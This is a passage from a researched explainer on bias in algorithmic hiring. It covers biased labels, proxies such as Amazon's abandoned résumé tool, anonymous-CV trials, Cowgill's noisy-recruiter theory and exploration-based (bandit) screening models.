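Many employers have no neutral measure of performance. Barocas and Selbst point out that "good" can reasonably be defined in many ways, such as high sales, a long stay or strong reviews, and that each definition can affect groups differently. Reviews can be biased because they are human judgements. In the example, if managers wrongly rate two of group B's nine good performers as poor, the model's prediction for group B falls from 90% to 70%, below group A's 80%, so even this fairly small bias cancels the reversal.

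*Decoding Gender Bias* (Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre, 2024) examined 60,000 mock video interviews on a platform for software engineers. Women's average ratings for code quality and problem solving were 12% of a standard deviation lower than men's. Differences in the code itself could explain some of that gap. However, the gap hardly changed when the platform began showing interviewers whether the code ran and gave correct answers, so uncertainty about whether the code worked was probably not the main cause.

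Ordinary validation would not expose this kind of bias, because it compares the model's predictions with the same biased ratings. Objective measures are safer, but Barocas and Selbst note that a hostile workplace can lower people's actual performance, in which case even a correct record of their work reflects how the employer treated them.

### Few examples and missing details

Past discrimination also leaves fewer examples to learn from. With ten hires from group B, one person's success or failure moves the group's success rate by ten percentage points. The shortage matters most when different traits predict success in different groups. Barocas and Selbst give the example of older employees who excel at a job but have different credentials from their more numerous younger colleagues. A model fitted to all of them will mostly learn to select for the younger employees' credentials.

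Houser's suggestion of copying women's records until the groups balance would address part of this by making errors about women count for more when the software fits the model. But ten copies of one woman's record contain no more information than the original, and if her rating was biased, every copy has the same biased rating.

A more refined correction gives extra weight to hires who resemble the applicants recruiters usually rejected. *Inverse Propensity Weighting for Evaluating Employee Assessments* proposes this so that estimates based on current employees also hold for candidates. In the example, each hire from group A counts as five applicants and each hire from group B as ten. This restores both groups to their original size but leaves the predictions at 80% and 90%. Every hire made a strong impression that the records omit, so reweighting the records cannot show how the less impressive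 applicants would have done.

The facts recorded about applicants can also be too coarse. Employers give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's university, though it may reveal little about skill. Members of some minorities are less likely to have attended prestigious universities, so a model that relies on reputation will overlook more of the capable applicants from these groups. Barocas and Selbst report that companies that looked beyond credentials found skilled people whom employers usually missed. But a university's name costs nothing to collect, and an employer may decide that more detailed information is not worth paying for.

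### Proxies

A developer might try to solve the problem by withholding group membership from the model. This would at least ensure equal treatment if no other input differed between the groups in the example. A model trained on "was hired" would then give all 200 applicants the same score, 15%.

However, résumés usually contain proxies, which are inputs that stand in for group membership. Suppose that group B consists of women and that 50 of them list a women's engineering society. Recruiters hired 5 of those 50 (10%) and 5 of the other 50 women. Among all applicants who didn't list the society, men included, they hired 25 of 150 (16.7%). The model therefore gives the society's members lower scores, although membership is unrelated to how well anyone works. A cut-off of 15% would reject all 50 members and pass everyone else, for an impact ratio of 0.5.

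In that case the developer could safely delete the society from the inputs. Deletion is harder to justify when a proxy also predicts performance. Barocas and Selbst describe a company called Evolv, which found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors of whether employees would quit. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, distance can also indicate race, so Evolv left it out, though other companies used it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious rule for deciding how strong a correlation with group membership is too strong, or how relevant an input must be to justify keeping it.

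### Amazon's abandoned tool

The best-known example of proxies in hiring comes from a Reuters report, Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), which relies on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. From 2014, an Amazon team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job and location. The models rated candidates from one to five stars. They learned to recognize some 50,000 terms from résumés Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

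By 2015 Amazon had realised that its models were not rating candidates for technical jobs neutrally between men and women. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. The models also gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the models neutral to the terms it had found, but this did not guarantee that they would not discriminate in other ways. It disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

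Besides discriminating, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and Dastin's sources said its results were almost random by the time Amazon closed the project. The same sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

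The case shows that a model can penalise women even when sex is not one of its inputs, and that removing the offending words one at a time gives little assurance that the bias is gone. Reuters gave no selection rates for the tool or for Amazon's recruiters, so the case does not show whether the tool was more biased than they were. It also does not show whether any woman lost a job because of the tool.

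It is also unclear exactly how the models came to penalise women. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman argues that a tool looking for résumés like those in its training data is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce. That is plausible for a tool that scores resemblance, but a model that predicts hiring decisions works differently. If 1,000 men and 100 women had applied and Amazon had hired 10% of each, the word "women's" would not have predicted rejection, even though far fewer women applied. The Reuters report does not specify what label the models used, so the effect of scarce data on women cannot be separated from the effect of biased decisions about them.

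### What happens when employers remove names

Removing names from résumés is more promising for human recruiters than for models, because recruiters cannot react to names they do not see. A model trained on past decisions learns from the choices of recruiters who did see the names, so hiding names from the model leaves the biased labels in place. Even with human recruiters, the results of anonymous résumé trials vary.

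*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated a trial run by France's public employment service. About 1,000 firms volunteered, 62% of those invited, and the service randomly assigned their vacancies to receive ordinary or anonymous résumés. Anonymity hurt minority candidates. The gap in interview rates between them and other candidates grew from 2.4 to 13 percentage points, according to J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*. The Connexion, a newspaper, reported that the chance of an interview fell from one in ten to one in 22 for candidates of foreign origin or from poor areas, and rose from one in eight to one in six for other candidates.

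Behaghel and colleagues offer two explanations. The firms that volunteered already treated minority candidates more favourably than the firms that declined, and anonymity stopped them from doing so. Anonymity also hid which candidates faced a difficult job market, so recruiters fully penalised gaps in work history that they might otherwise have overlooked. Similarly, a model that cannot use group membership must interpret a career gap the same way for everyone, even if the gap predicts poor performance in one group but not in another. Rambachan and Roth conclude that allowing a model to use race may sometimes reduce discrimination.

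A trial in Helsinki had the opposite result. In 2020 the city required anonymous screening for 13 job titles, and managers saw candidates' names only after choosing whom to interview. *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot* (Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola, 2023) compared these jobs with the city's other vacancies before and during the trial. Normally, 8% of applicants with Finnish-sounding names and 4% of those with foreign-sounding names got an interview. The trial raised the chances of applicants with foreign-sounding names by about five percentage points relative to the others, enough to close the gap, and the effect on hiring was at least as large. It did not detectably change women's chances relative to men's, but women were already more likely to be hired.

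The Helsinki estimates come from only 99 vacancies and 62 hires, and records confirm anonymity in just 44% of the vacancies. Still, the contrast with France fits the idea that employers who volunteer differ from employers in general. When Helsinki later made anonymity optional, the managers who chose it differed from the rest in age, sex and language, but Kanninen and colleagues could not tell whether they were more or less prejudiced.

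Fairer interview selection may also fail to produce fairer hiring. A Swedish study that Kanninen and colleagues cite found that anonymous applications equalised interview chances for women and for immigrants, but only women received more job offers. Rinne (2025), in *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, reviewed trials in seven countries and concluded that the method can reduce discrimination only where it is high, and may simply postpone it to a later stage.

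If removing inputs is unreliable, a developer could instead alter the data before training, as the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone recommends to prevent unequal outcomes. In the example, that could mean relabelling ten of the rejected applicants from group B as hired. This is easy if the developer knows that 40 people in each group could do the job. An employer with only its own records does not know that, and Barocas and Selbst warn that there is often no obvious way to remove past discrimination from historical data. Any correction therefore depends on outside evidence or an assumption about how qualified the groups are.

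### Biased data or biased programmers

Houser also attributed some of the bias in software to the people who write it, and wanted more diverse teams to build it. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested the two explanations against each other in *Biased Programmers?*. About 400 machine-learning engineers, most of them from a university bootcamp, each wrote a program to predict mathematics scores from biographical facts like those on a job application. The researchers had the actual scores of the 20,000 people in the prediction task, so they could measure errors directly. They also altered only the sex on some records to see whether the predictions changed.

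One randomly chosen group of engineers received representative training data. Another received a skewed sample. An earlier summary of *Biased Programmers?* describes this sample as a "dataset of convenience" made up of people who fit common expectations about who is good at mathematics. A third group received the skewed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received both, plus a short guide to correcting for unrepresentative samples.

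Most of the bias in the predictions came from the data. Representative data helped directly, but a third of its benefit came from engineers working longer and responding more to incentives. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. But only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

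Mixed teams still had an advantage in accuracy. Two men's programs tended to make the same errors, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's cancelled more errors than averaging two men's. Reminders also improved accuracy, mainly by reducing random variation rather than bias. The technical guide reduced bias among engineers who understood it, but most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

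These results suggest that spending on better data is a better way to remove bias than relying on a diverse team or a warning. But the experiment tested only one kind of faulty data. Its label was a standardised test score, which was available for everyone. By contrast, an employer that trains a model on its recruiters' decisions cannot remove the recruiters' bias just by collecting a more representative sample of those decisions.

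## When noise in past decisions lets a model correct bias

More data from biased decisions does not usually help a model correct the bias, but Bo Cowgill identified an exception. If recruiters are inconsistent enough, they sometimes interview people they would normally reject, and the results can show that these people were better than the recruiters assumed. But the model then applies its own rule without noise, and this consistency alone can leave a disfavoured group worse off.

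### When consistency widens a gap

Suppose groups A and B are equally good, with quality following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A screener deducts 0.5 from everyone in group B and sets a bar that passes 10% of group A. If the scores also contain independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 5.1% of group B pass, for an impact ratio of 0.51. With the same deduction but no noise, 3.7% pass and the ratio falls to 0.37.

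As in the earlier example of recruiters who underrate every woman, noise makes the penalty smaller relative to the spread of scores. It raises the standard deviation of the scores from 1 to √2, or about 1.41, so the deduction falls from 0.5 to 0.35 standard deviations.

Removing the noise also raises the average quality of the people who pass, from 1.24 to 1.76 in group A and from 1.45 to 2.18 in group B. An employer that tracked only the quality of its hires would consider the new screen a success.

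The result changes if the employer knows that its impressions are unreliable and falls back on what it believes about each group. Its assessment of an applicant is then

assessment = w × impression + (1 − w) × believed group average

where w is the share of the variation in impressions within a group that reflects real differences between applicants. In the example, w is 1/2 with noise and 1 without it. Suppose the employer wrongly believes that group B's average is −0.5. With noise, its assessments bunch around the group averages, with a standard deviation of only 0.71, so the same error of 0.5 now amounts to 0.71 standard deviations. Only 2.3% of group B pass. Removing the noise helps them.

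| Impact ratio for group B | With noise | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Screener takes impressions at face value | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Employer falls back on group averages | 0.23 | 0.37 |

The recruiters in Lerner and Bergman's study seem closer to the first row, since even their most confident predictions were often wrong.

### Job tests at 1,363 stores

The second row follows a model that Autor and Scarborough tested with data from a national retailer in *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (2004), published in its final version as *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (2008). Black and Hispanic applicants score lower on average on many standardised tests, so researchers and regulators had generally expected job tests to improve hiring at the expense of minorities.

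Between June 1999 and June 2000, the retailer's 1,363 stores replaced paper application forms with computer terminals that gave a 100-question personality test. Managers received each applicant's score with a colour code, and the company strongly discouraged them from hiring anyone in the lowest quarter. Managers still interviewed applicants and made the final choice. Because stores switched at different times, Autor and Scarborough could compare those that had the test with those that did not yet have it. Their sample contained 33,924 hires, 8,363 of whom had taken the test.

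Black applicants scored 0.19 standard deviations lower than white applicants on average, and Hispanic applicants 0.12 lower. Yet the test had no measurable effect on the racial mix of hires. People hired with the test stayed 10 to 12% longer, which helped the company with its main problem, high turnover. The gain was about 23 days for both Black and white workers and 13 days for Hispanic workers, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance.

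Autor and Scarborough explain this with relative bias, the difference between the bias of the new screen and that of the old one. If managers' informal judgements already reflected the same average differences as the test, the scores did not lower their view of minority applicants as a group. The scores helped managers choose better within each group. Black hiring did not fall, as it would have if the test had been more biased against Black applicants than the managers were. Nor did the average tenure of Black workers rise, as it would have if such a test had held them to a higher standard.

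Autor and Scarborough concluded from a simulation that the test and the managers were probably both unbiased in absolute terms. This conclusion is less secure than the finding about relative bias. It relies on length of employment as the measure of a good hire, but a worker may leave early because of how a store treats them.

The retailer's test scored answers to personality questions. A model trained on managers' past choices might be more or less biased than the managers, depending on what it can learn from those choices.

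### What a model learns from inconsistent recruiters

Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, worked out when such a model improves on the people it learns from. A recruiter has two candidates and can interview only one. A type 1 candidate passes the interview with probability p1, and a type 0 candidate with a lower probability, p0. The recruiter earns a reward r if the chosen candidate passes but also gets a personal benefit b from choosing type 0. A random shock η, such as a change of mood, can push the decision either way. The recruiter chooses type 1 if

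r·p1 + η > r·p0 + b

The probability that a recruiter chooses type 1 is called q. Cowgill considers recruiters whose bias outweighs the reward for choosing well, so q is below one half. Without noise, they never choose type 1. As the noise grows, q approaches one half, the same as a coin toss.

The company's records show only whether each candidate received an offer. A candidate who never had an interview looks the same as one who failed it. Type 1 candidates therefore have a recorded success rate of q·p1, and type 0 candidates have one of (1 − q)·p0. The model always selects the type with the higher recorded rate, so it selects type 1 only if q·p1 > (1 − q)·p0, which rearranges to

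q > p0 / (p0 + p1)

Suppose p1 is 0.5 and p0 is 0.3. The threshold is then 0.3 / 0.8, or 0.375. If q is 0.2, 34% of the recruiters' picks pass the interview (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3). The recorded success rates are 10% for type 1 and 24% for type 0, so the model always selects type 0. The pass rate falls to 30%, and type 1 candidates, who used to get a fifth of the interviews, get none. If q is 0.4, 38% of the recruiters' picks pass. The recorded rates are 20% for type 1 and 18% for type 0, so the model always selects type 1, and the pass rate rises to 50%.

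| q | Recorded success, type 1 | Recorded success, type 0 | Recruiters' pass rate | Model's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 24% | 34% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 18% | 38% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 15% | 40% | 50% |

A small amount of noise is therefore worse than none for an employer thinking of switching to a model. The model just repeats the recruiters' decisions if they contain no noise. If they contain a little, the model stops hiring the type 1 candidates whom recruiters sometimes hired by chance, and it learns too little from those past hires to make up for the loss.

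The noise must be large to reach the threshold. If the shocks follow a bell curve, their standard deviation must be about three times the net bias, b − r(p1 − p0). Less noise is needed when the recruiters are overlooking much better candidates. The threshold would be 0.25 if p1 were 0.9, and 0.46 if p1 were 0.35.

This is a serious limitation for diversity. If the two types are equally good, the threshold is one half, which biased recruiters never reach. The model then always selects the type the recruiters prefer, however noisy they are. Cowgill's mechanism corrects bias that makes an employer miss better candidates, but it does not help a group that is just as good as the favoured one.

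The same condition applies when recruiters call back each group at a different rate. A model trained on this label favours the disadvantaged group only if the ratio of its interviewees' pass rate to the other group's exceeds 1 divided by the impact ratio. Black interviewees would have to pass about 1.5 times as often as white interviewees at the callback rates in Bertrand and Mullainathan's audit, and about 1.09 times as often at the rates Kline, Rose and Walters found. Interviewees from a group held to a higher bar tend to be better, but not necessarily by enough to meet this condition, as in the earlier example with 200 applicants.

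Types don't have to be demographic groups. Recruiters may prefer graduates of famous universities to better candidates from elsewhere, and a model that corrects this could change the gender or ethnic mix as a side effect.

The threshold arises because the model counts people who never had an interview as failures. If the company also recorded who had interviews, a developer could compare pass rates among interviewees alone. Among 1,000 pairs of candidates at q = 0.2, recruiters would interview 200 of type 1, of whom 100 would pass, and 800 of type 0, of whom 240 would pass. These pass rates, 50% and 30%, are the true ones, so even a little noise would be enough to reveal them given plenty of records. Cowgill analyses the cruder label, which treats people without interviews as failures, because firms often use it, and he regards his results as a lower bound on what software could achieve.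 Comparing interviewees alone faces the selective labels problem if recruiters know things about candidates that the records omit.

### Why some bias usually remains

Even above the threshold, the model underrates type 1. At q = 0.4 it puts their advantage at 20 to 18, a ratio of 1.11, although the true ratio is 0.5 / 0.3, or 1.67. The two ratios match only at q = 0.5, when recruiters choose at random. Cowgill considers random choice extremely unlikely in practice, since screening is meant to choose better-than-average people.

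The remaining error matters once candidates differ in other ways. Suppose a referral raises a type 0 candidate's chance of passing from 30% to 35%, and recruiters still choose type 0 candidates 60% of the time. The recorded success rate for referred type 0 candidates is 0.6 × 0.35, or 21%, compared with 20% for type 1. The model would rank a referred type 0 candidate with a 35% chance of passing above a type 1 candidate with a 50% chance.

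Bias in the interviews sets a stricter limit. Suppose interviewers wrongly fail a fraction δ of the type 1 candidates who deserve to pass. The recorded success rate for type 1 becomes q(1 − δ)p1. At q = 0.4, the model stops selecting type 1 once δ exceeds 10%. At q = 0.5, the limit rises to 40%, and beyond that no amount of noise in the choice of interviewees can help. Cowgill proves that such a limit exists in general, assuming that the interviewers' verdicts are biased but not noisy.

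### Why good fit can be a bad sign

Developers usually judge a model by how well it predicts past outcomes held back from its training. One common measure is how often the model scores a past candidate who received an offer above one who did not, counting ties as half. In the example, this figure is 79% when recruiters have no noise and 52%, barely better than chance, when q is 0.4. Yet the model changes nothing in the first case and raises the pass rate from 38% to 50% in the second.

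This is because consistent recruiters are easy to predict. Their records contain a strong pattern, which is partly their bias. As with biased ratings, testing the model on more of the same records would not reveal the problem. Cowgill warns that engineers who avoid projects with poor fit will avoid the ones where machine learning could do most to reduce bias. But poor fit can also mean that a model does not work, as with Amazon's abandoned tool, which gave almost random results. To find out whether a model improves on recruiters, an employer has to compare the two directly.

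The argument is also a reason against training a model on the best recruiters' decisions. Cowgill cites research suggesting that experts are more consistent than other people but may be more biased towards their own area of expertise. Their decisions may be better on average but still make worse training data, because experts rarely try unusual candidates. An employer that trains its recruiters to agree with one another before it collects data could have the same problem.

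Once a successful model makes the decisions, the candidates it rejects also no longer get interviews by accident. The model therefore gets no data showing whether those candidates have improved or the job has changed. Cowgill notes that deliberate exploration makes much better use of each interview than accidental noise does.

### An experiment with software engineers

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, tested the theory at a large multinational company that was hiring software engineers at one location. The company had trained a model on four years of applications for the job. The model used education, work history, listed skills and other words in the résumé to predict whether a candidate had received an offer. The developers did not correct for the fact that only some candidates had been interviewed. It was therefore the kind of model Cowgill's theory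 describes, and it could well have learned the recruiters' bias.

The model scored about 40,000 applicants over roughly a year and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. A computer chose half of these at random to get an interview automatically. The other half went through ordinary human screening, as did everyone with a lower score. Neither the candidates nor the interviewers knew about the experiment.

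Recruiters working without the model chose about 50% of the 800 or so high scorers. Another 20% withdrew before a decision, usually because they had taken another job. The remaining 30% were people whom the model approved and the recruiters rejected. Cowgill could not identify each of them individually, but he could estimate how they performed as a group:

pass rate of the extra interviewees = (difference in offer rates) / (difference in interview rates)

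The differences are between the half with automatic interviews and the half without. The two halves differed only in the coin toss, so any extra offers must have come from the extra interviews.

About 37% of the extra interviewees passed and received an offer. Cowgill reports that they were "+14%" more likely to pass than candidates whom both the recruiters and the model had chosen. Of those who received offers, 87% accepted. Cowgill puts this at 18% more likely than usual in the abstract and about 15% in the main text. He also writes "+30%" for the rise in interviews from about 50% to 80%, so these figures may be percentage points. The extra candidates were 12% less likely to show signs of a competing offer when they negotiated, which fits the idea that other employers were overlooking them too.

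Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the lines of code they added or deleted each day. This measure is crude because good programmers sometimes write less code. However, colleagues reviewed every contribution, and the company did not reward people for the number of lines.

These results come from a small sample. Each half had about 400 people, and the model added about 120 interviews, which led to around 44 offers and 39 hires. The rounded figures imply a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way on the 37% pass rate, though Cowgill's adjustments for candidates' characteristics may have narrowed it. The size of the advantage over other candidates is therefore quite uncertain.

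Interviewers rated the model's picks higher than other candidates for cultural fit and leadership, qualities that people often think only humans can judge, but no higher for general aptitude. Cowgill suggests that recruiters judge cultural fit and leadership in an especially noisy and biased way. Alternatively, the model may have learned what the company's interviewers liked, since it was trained on their verdicts.

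### Who gained

Cowgill reports that the model increased the hiring of "non-traditional" candidates and that the performance gains came from them. His list of such candidates includes women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, and people with no referral, no previous work experience or no experience at a competitor. The 2020 draft gives no figures for women or minorities, and its abstract mentions only the other kinds of candidate. The draft supports the claim that the model helped women and minorities at this company, but it doesn't support an estimate of how much the model narrowed a diversity gap.

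The experiment's design also made gains more likely than losses, because the model could overturn a rejection but could not reject anyone. Everyone the recruiters wanted to interview still got an interview, so the harm that Cowgill's theory predicts for insufficiently noisy settings could not have occurred. An employer that used the model as its only screen would get a different result. The high scorers made up about 30% of the company's hires from this pool. The other 70% or so were applicants the model had given less than a 10% chance, and the company would not have interviewed any of them if it had used the same cut-off without human screening.

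The company was also unusual in making an offer to anyone who met its standard, so an extra interview for one candidate did not take a job away from another. Where the number of jobs is fixed, each additional hire from one group displaces someone else.

Cowgill warns against judging a model by inspecting its weights. A model can penalise a trait and still help the people who have it, if recruiters penalised it more. Suppose recruiters interview 5% of inexperienced applicants and 20% of others, and a model would interview 10% and 20%. The model would still penalise inexperience, but it would double inexperienced applicants' chance of an interview. In the experiment, a trait's weight and the model's actual effect on applicants with that trait often had opposite signs.

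### Was noise the reason?

The model's better results could have causes other than noise. If noise produced them, the model should do best with candidates whom recruiters usually rejected but judged inconsistently, because only those candidates would have successful interviews in the records. Cowgill reports that the strongest effects came from such candidates.

This evidence is only suggestive because nobody varied the noise experimentally. Candidates whom recruiters judge inconsistently may differ in other ways, such as having unusual careers that a model can analyze more thoroughly. The draft also gives few details of the test, since its section on the role of noise is another empty heading and the finding appears only in short statements in the abstract and introduction.

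Cowgill also found that a simple linear formula with a few variables could reproduce 70 to 90% of the benefit, so the recruiters' main failing was giving the wrong weight to a few facts. This fits the noise theory, which explains how a model could learn better weights from the recruiters' own records. But simple formulas often outperform experts even without learning from the experts' mistakes.

The theory requires the noise to be unrelated to candidates' quality. Suppose instead that recruiters choose 40% of type 1 candidates because they notice real signs of promise that the records omit. Half of those they choose pass, but only about 17% of the rest would have, so 30% of all type 1 candidates would pass, the same as type 0. The records would match the q = 0.4 row of the table, and the model would again select every type 1 candidate. The pass rate would fall from 38% to 30%, because the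 model can't see the signs recruiters used and would also select the type 1 candidates they had turned down.

Some evidence suggests that recruiters' inconsistency is mostly noise. At the firm that Li, Raymond and Bergman studied, strict screeners' picks did no better than lenient screeners' picks, which is hard to explain if the strict screeners had better information. In Cowgill's experiment, which provides a more direct check, recruiters rated candidates from 1 to 5 after the model had approved them. The ratings alone predicted who would pass the interview, but they added nothing once Cowgill accounted for the model's score. Recruiters apparently knew little of value that was missing from the résumé data. They seem to have sensed this, since they agreed with 85% of the model's choices when told about them but only 60% when judging independently, excluding candidates who had withdrawn.

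Those ratings cover only candidates the model rated highly, and only one job. Recruiters may have more useful private information when they know applicants' previous employers or speak to applicants before deciding. Noise may also vary by characteristic. Cowgill acknowledges the possibility that recruiters treat a college major or grade average inconsistently enough for a model to correct those biases, while bias about race or gender is "too entrenched and consistent" for a model to overcome.

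The theory also assumes that a model has enough data to estimate success rates accurately. This company had several hundred thousand past applications for a single kind of job. A firm with a few hundred could have too few successful outsiders for a model to learn from, even if its recruiters' decisions were very noisy.

Cowgill's report of the experiment has been a working paper since at least 2017 and was once titled "The Labor Market Effects of Hiring through Machine Learning". His 2023 CV still listed it as a working paper, but his May 2026 CV does not include it among his selected publications or his papers under review or in progress. In the 2020 draft, some comparisons between the model's candidates and the recruiters' still contain the placeholder "X%". Cowgill cites two other direct comparisons in which algorithms were less biased than people, but they concerned judges' decisions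 and the choice of company directors, so neither tests his explanation for ordinary job applicants.

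## Algorithms designed to interview overlooked applicants

Because past decisions were noisy, an employer can see how a few people did whom its recruiters would normally have rejected. It can also collect such results deliberately, by interviewing some applicants partly to learn how they do. This approach, called exploration, addresses the selective labels problem, which correcting old records cannot solve.

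### Hiring as a bandit problem

Statisticians call this repeated choice a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates and learns about a machine only by playing it. Playing the machine with the best record is exploitation, and trying a less familiar one is exploration. In a contextual bandit problem, the gambler also sees information about each machine before choosing. For an employer, that information is the application, the choice is whether to interview, and the payoff is the value of a successful hire minus the cost of the interview.

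An ordinary supervised model only exploits what it has already learned, so some of its mistakes can go uncorrected. An employer discovers that the model overrates a group by interviewing its members, but interviews few people from a group the model underrates, so that error can persist.

*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) shows that always hiring the candidate who looks best can cause lasting discrimination without any prejudice. In its model, firms hire one after another, each choosing the candidate with the highest predicted skill based on shared records of how past hires turned out. The groups are equally skilled, but the same credentials can mean different things in each, so firms must learn about each group separately. If the groups are the same size, the average loss per hire from misjudging candidates shrinks towards zero as records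 accumulate. If one group is smaller, a few unlucky early hires can leave it permanently underrated. Its candidates must then outscore the best of a larger number of majority candidates, so firms rarely hire from the group and learn little more about it.

Komiyama and Noda's main remedy is to subsidise hiring people firms know little about, and to end the subsidy once the records are good enough. They also consider the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one minority finalist for each job. The rule can break the cycle, but it may deny skilled majority candidates a chance, so they favour using it temporarily.

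### The upper-confidence-bound rule

A common way to build exploration into a model is to score each applicant optimistically. The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule uses

score = estimate + α × uncertainty

Each applicant's score is an estimate plus α times its uncertainty. The estimate is the predicted chance that an interview will lead to a hire, the uncertainty is the margin of error around it, and α determines how much weight learning gets. Suppose a graduate of a university that many applicants attended has an estimate of 0.30 and an uncertainty of 0.02, while a career changer has 0.25 and 0.08. If α is 1, their scores are 0.32 and 0.33, so the career changer gets the interview. If α is 0, the rule is the same as ordinary supervised learning and the graduate gets it. The career changer scores higher once α is above about 0.83.

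The bonus for uncertainty shrinks as evidence comes in. Quadrupling the number of relevant records typically halves the uncertainty. If the estimate for career changers is still 0.25 by then, their score falls to 0.29 and the graduate scores higher. If their interviews have gone well and the estimate has risen to 0.35, they no longer need the bonus to outscore the graduate.

Li and colleagues measure uncertainty by how unusual an applicant is compared with the people in the training data. For a single trait, they divide the applicant's distance from the average by the square root of the sum of the squared distances of everyone in the training data. If 10 of 100 past interviewees were career changers, the uncertainty is 0.30 for a career changer and 0.03 for anyone else. With many traits, the calculation accounts for how the traits vary together.

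This rule sometimes passes over the applicant with better prospects in order to learn about someone else. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) points out that this happens in a shrinking share of decisions, but that the total number of people who lose out to a less qualified applicant can still be large. In *Fairness in Learning* (2016), Joseph, Kearns and colleagues proposed a stricter standard: an algorithm may never favour a worse applicant over a better one, however uncertain its predictions are. Their method puts a range around each prediction and gives the same chance to applicants whose ranges overlap. In the example, the ranges are 0.28–0.32 and 0.17–0.33, so the employer would have to draw lots between the two applicants and anyone else whose range overlapped with either. *Fairness in Learning* also proves that this guarantee slows learning, in some settings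 drastically.

Deliberate exploration may also be unnecessary. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018) proved that a rule that never deliberately explores does nearly as well as any other if the people it assesses are varied enough, because their ordinary variation provides the information that exploration would. Komiyama and Noda's result suggests that this may fail for a small group that firms already underrate, so theory alone does not show how much exploration would help a real employer.

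### What the models selected at one firm

Li and colleagues tested the idea on records from the Fortune 500 firm whose screeners they had studied. They started with 258,527 applications and removed campus recruiting, temporary jobs, duplicates and cancelled postings, which left 88,666 from January 2016 to April 2019. The firm interviewed about 5% of these applicants and hired about a tenth of those it interviewed.

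The researchers built two models, one using supervised learning and one using the UCB rule with α set to 1.96. The models began with the same predictions and differed only in the UCB model's exploration bonus. Both used 106 facts about each applicant, including education, work history, referrals, race and gender, to predict whether the firm would hire the person if it interviewed them. The researchers first trained them on the 2,617 people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, so the models did not treat applicants rejected without an interview as failures. Each model then selected as many of the 39,947 applicants from 2018 onwards as the recruiters had. After every 100 applicants, the researchers refitted each model with any available results for its picks.

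| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hiring yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploration | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

The hiring yield is the share of interviewees whom the firm hires. The two models' yields are estimates because many of the applicants they selected never had an interview.

Black and Hispanic applicants made up about 13% of the pool. The figures therefore imply that recruiters selected them at about 0.68 times the rate of everyone else, the supervised learning model at 0.29 times and the exploring model at 2.1 times. With the exploring model, Asian applicants' share of interviews fell from 57% to 43%, while White applicants' share barely changed.

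Danielle Li told Eastwood in *Exploration-based algorithms can improve hiring quality and diversity* that the algorithm explored Black and Hispanic candidates more because they were rarer, not because it targeted them. Their bonuses were only slightly larger on average, but a slight advantage can matter a great deal when a firm interviews just one applicant in 20. If scores follow a bell curve, moving a group up by 0.3 standard deviations raises its pass rate from 5% to about 9%.

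Exploration did not help all underrepresented groups equally. It selected more women than the recruiters did, but fewer than supervised learning. Women were a third of applicants, so being female did not make an applicant very unusual. An employer mainly concerned with the share of women would have done better here without the exploration bonus.

### Estimating results for people nobody interviewed

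The demographic figures are simple counts, but the hiring yields face the selective labels problem. Li and colleagues approached it in three ways.

They ranked the 2,275 people whom the firm interviewed in 2018 and 2019 by each model's score and by a prediction of how much recruiters would have liked them. Among people in the top half of only one ranking, the firm had hired 16.6% of those favoured by the exploring model and 6.3% of those favoured by the recruiters' ranking. The same comparison between the two models gave 10.7% for exploration and 8.2% for supervised learning. These figures are actual hiring outcomes, but they leave out everyone the recruiters rejected before the interview stage, including any very weak applicants they were right to reject.

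The yields of 32% and 27% come from the second method, which reweights the interviewees to resemble each model's picks. Suppose a firm interviewed 90 people with business degrees and hired 9, and interviewed 10 with physics degrees and hired 3. A model that would interview 50 of each has an estimated yield of 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30%, or 20%. Half the weight in that estimate comes from only ten people, so estimates for rarely interviewed applicants can be unreliable.

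Reweighting can also mislead if recruiters chose people for qualities that the records omit, as in the earlier example with 200 applicants. That is less likely here than at many firms, because screeners never met or spoke to applicants and the firm's software reduced applications to standard fields. The screeners did see some details that the models lacked, such as which university an applicant attended rather than just its rank. But, as noted earlier, the applicants picked by strict screeners did no better than those picked by lenient ones, which suggests that screeners made little use of such details.

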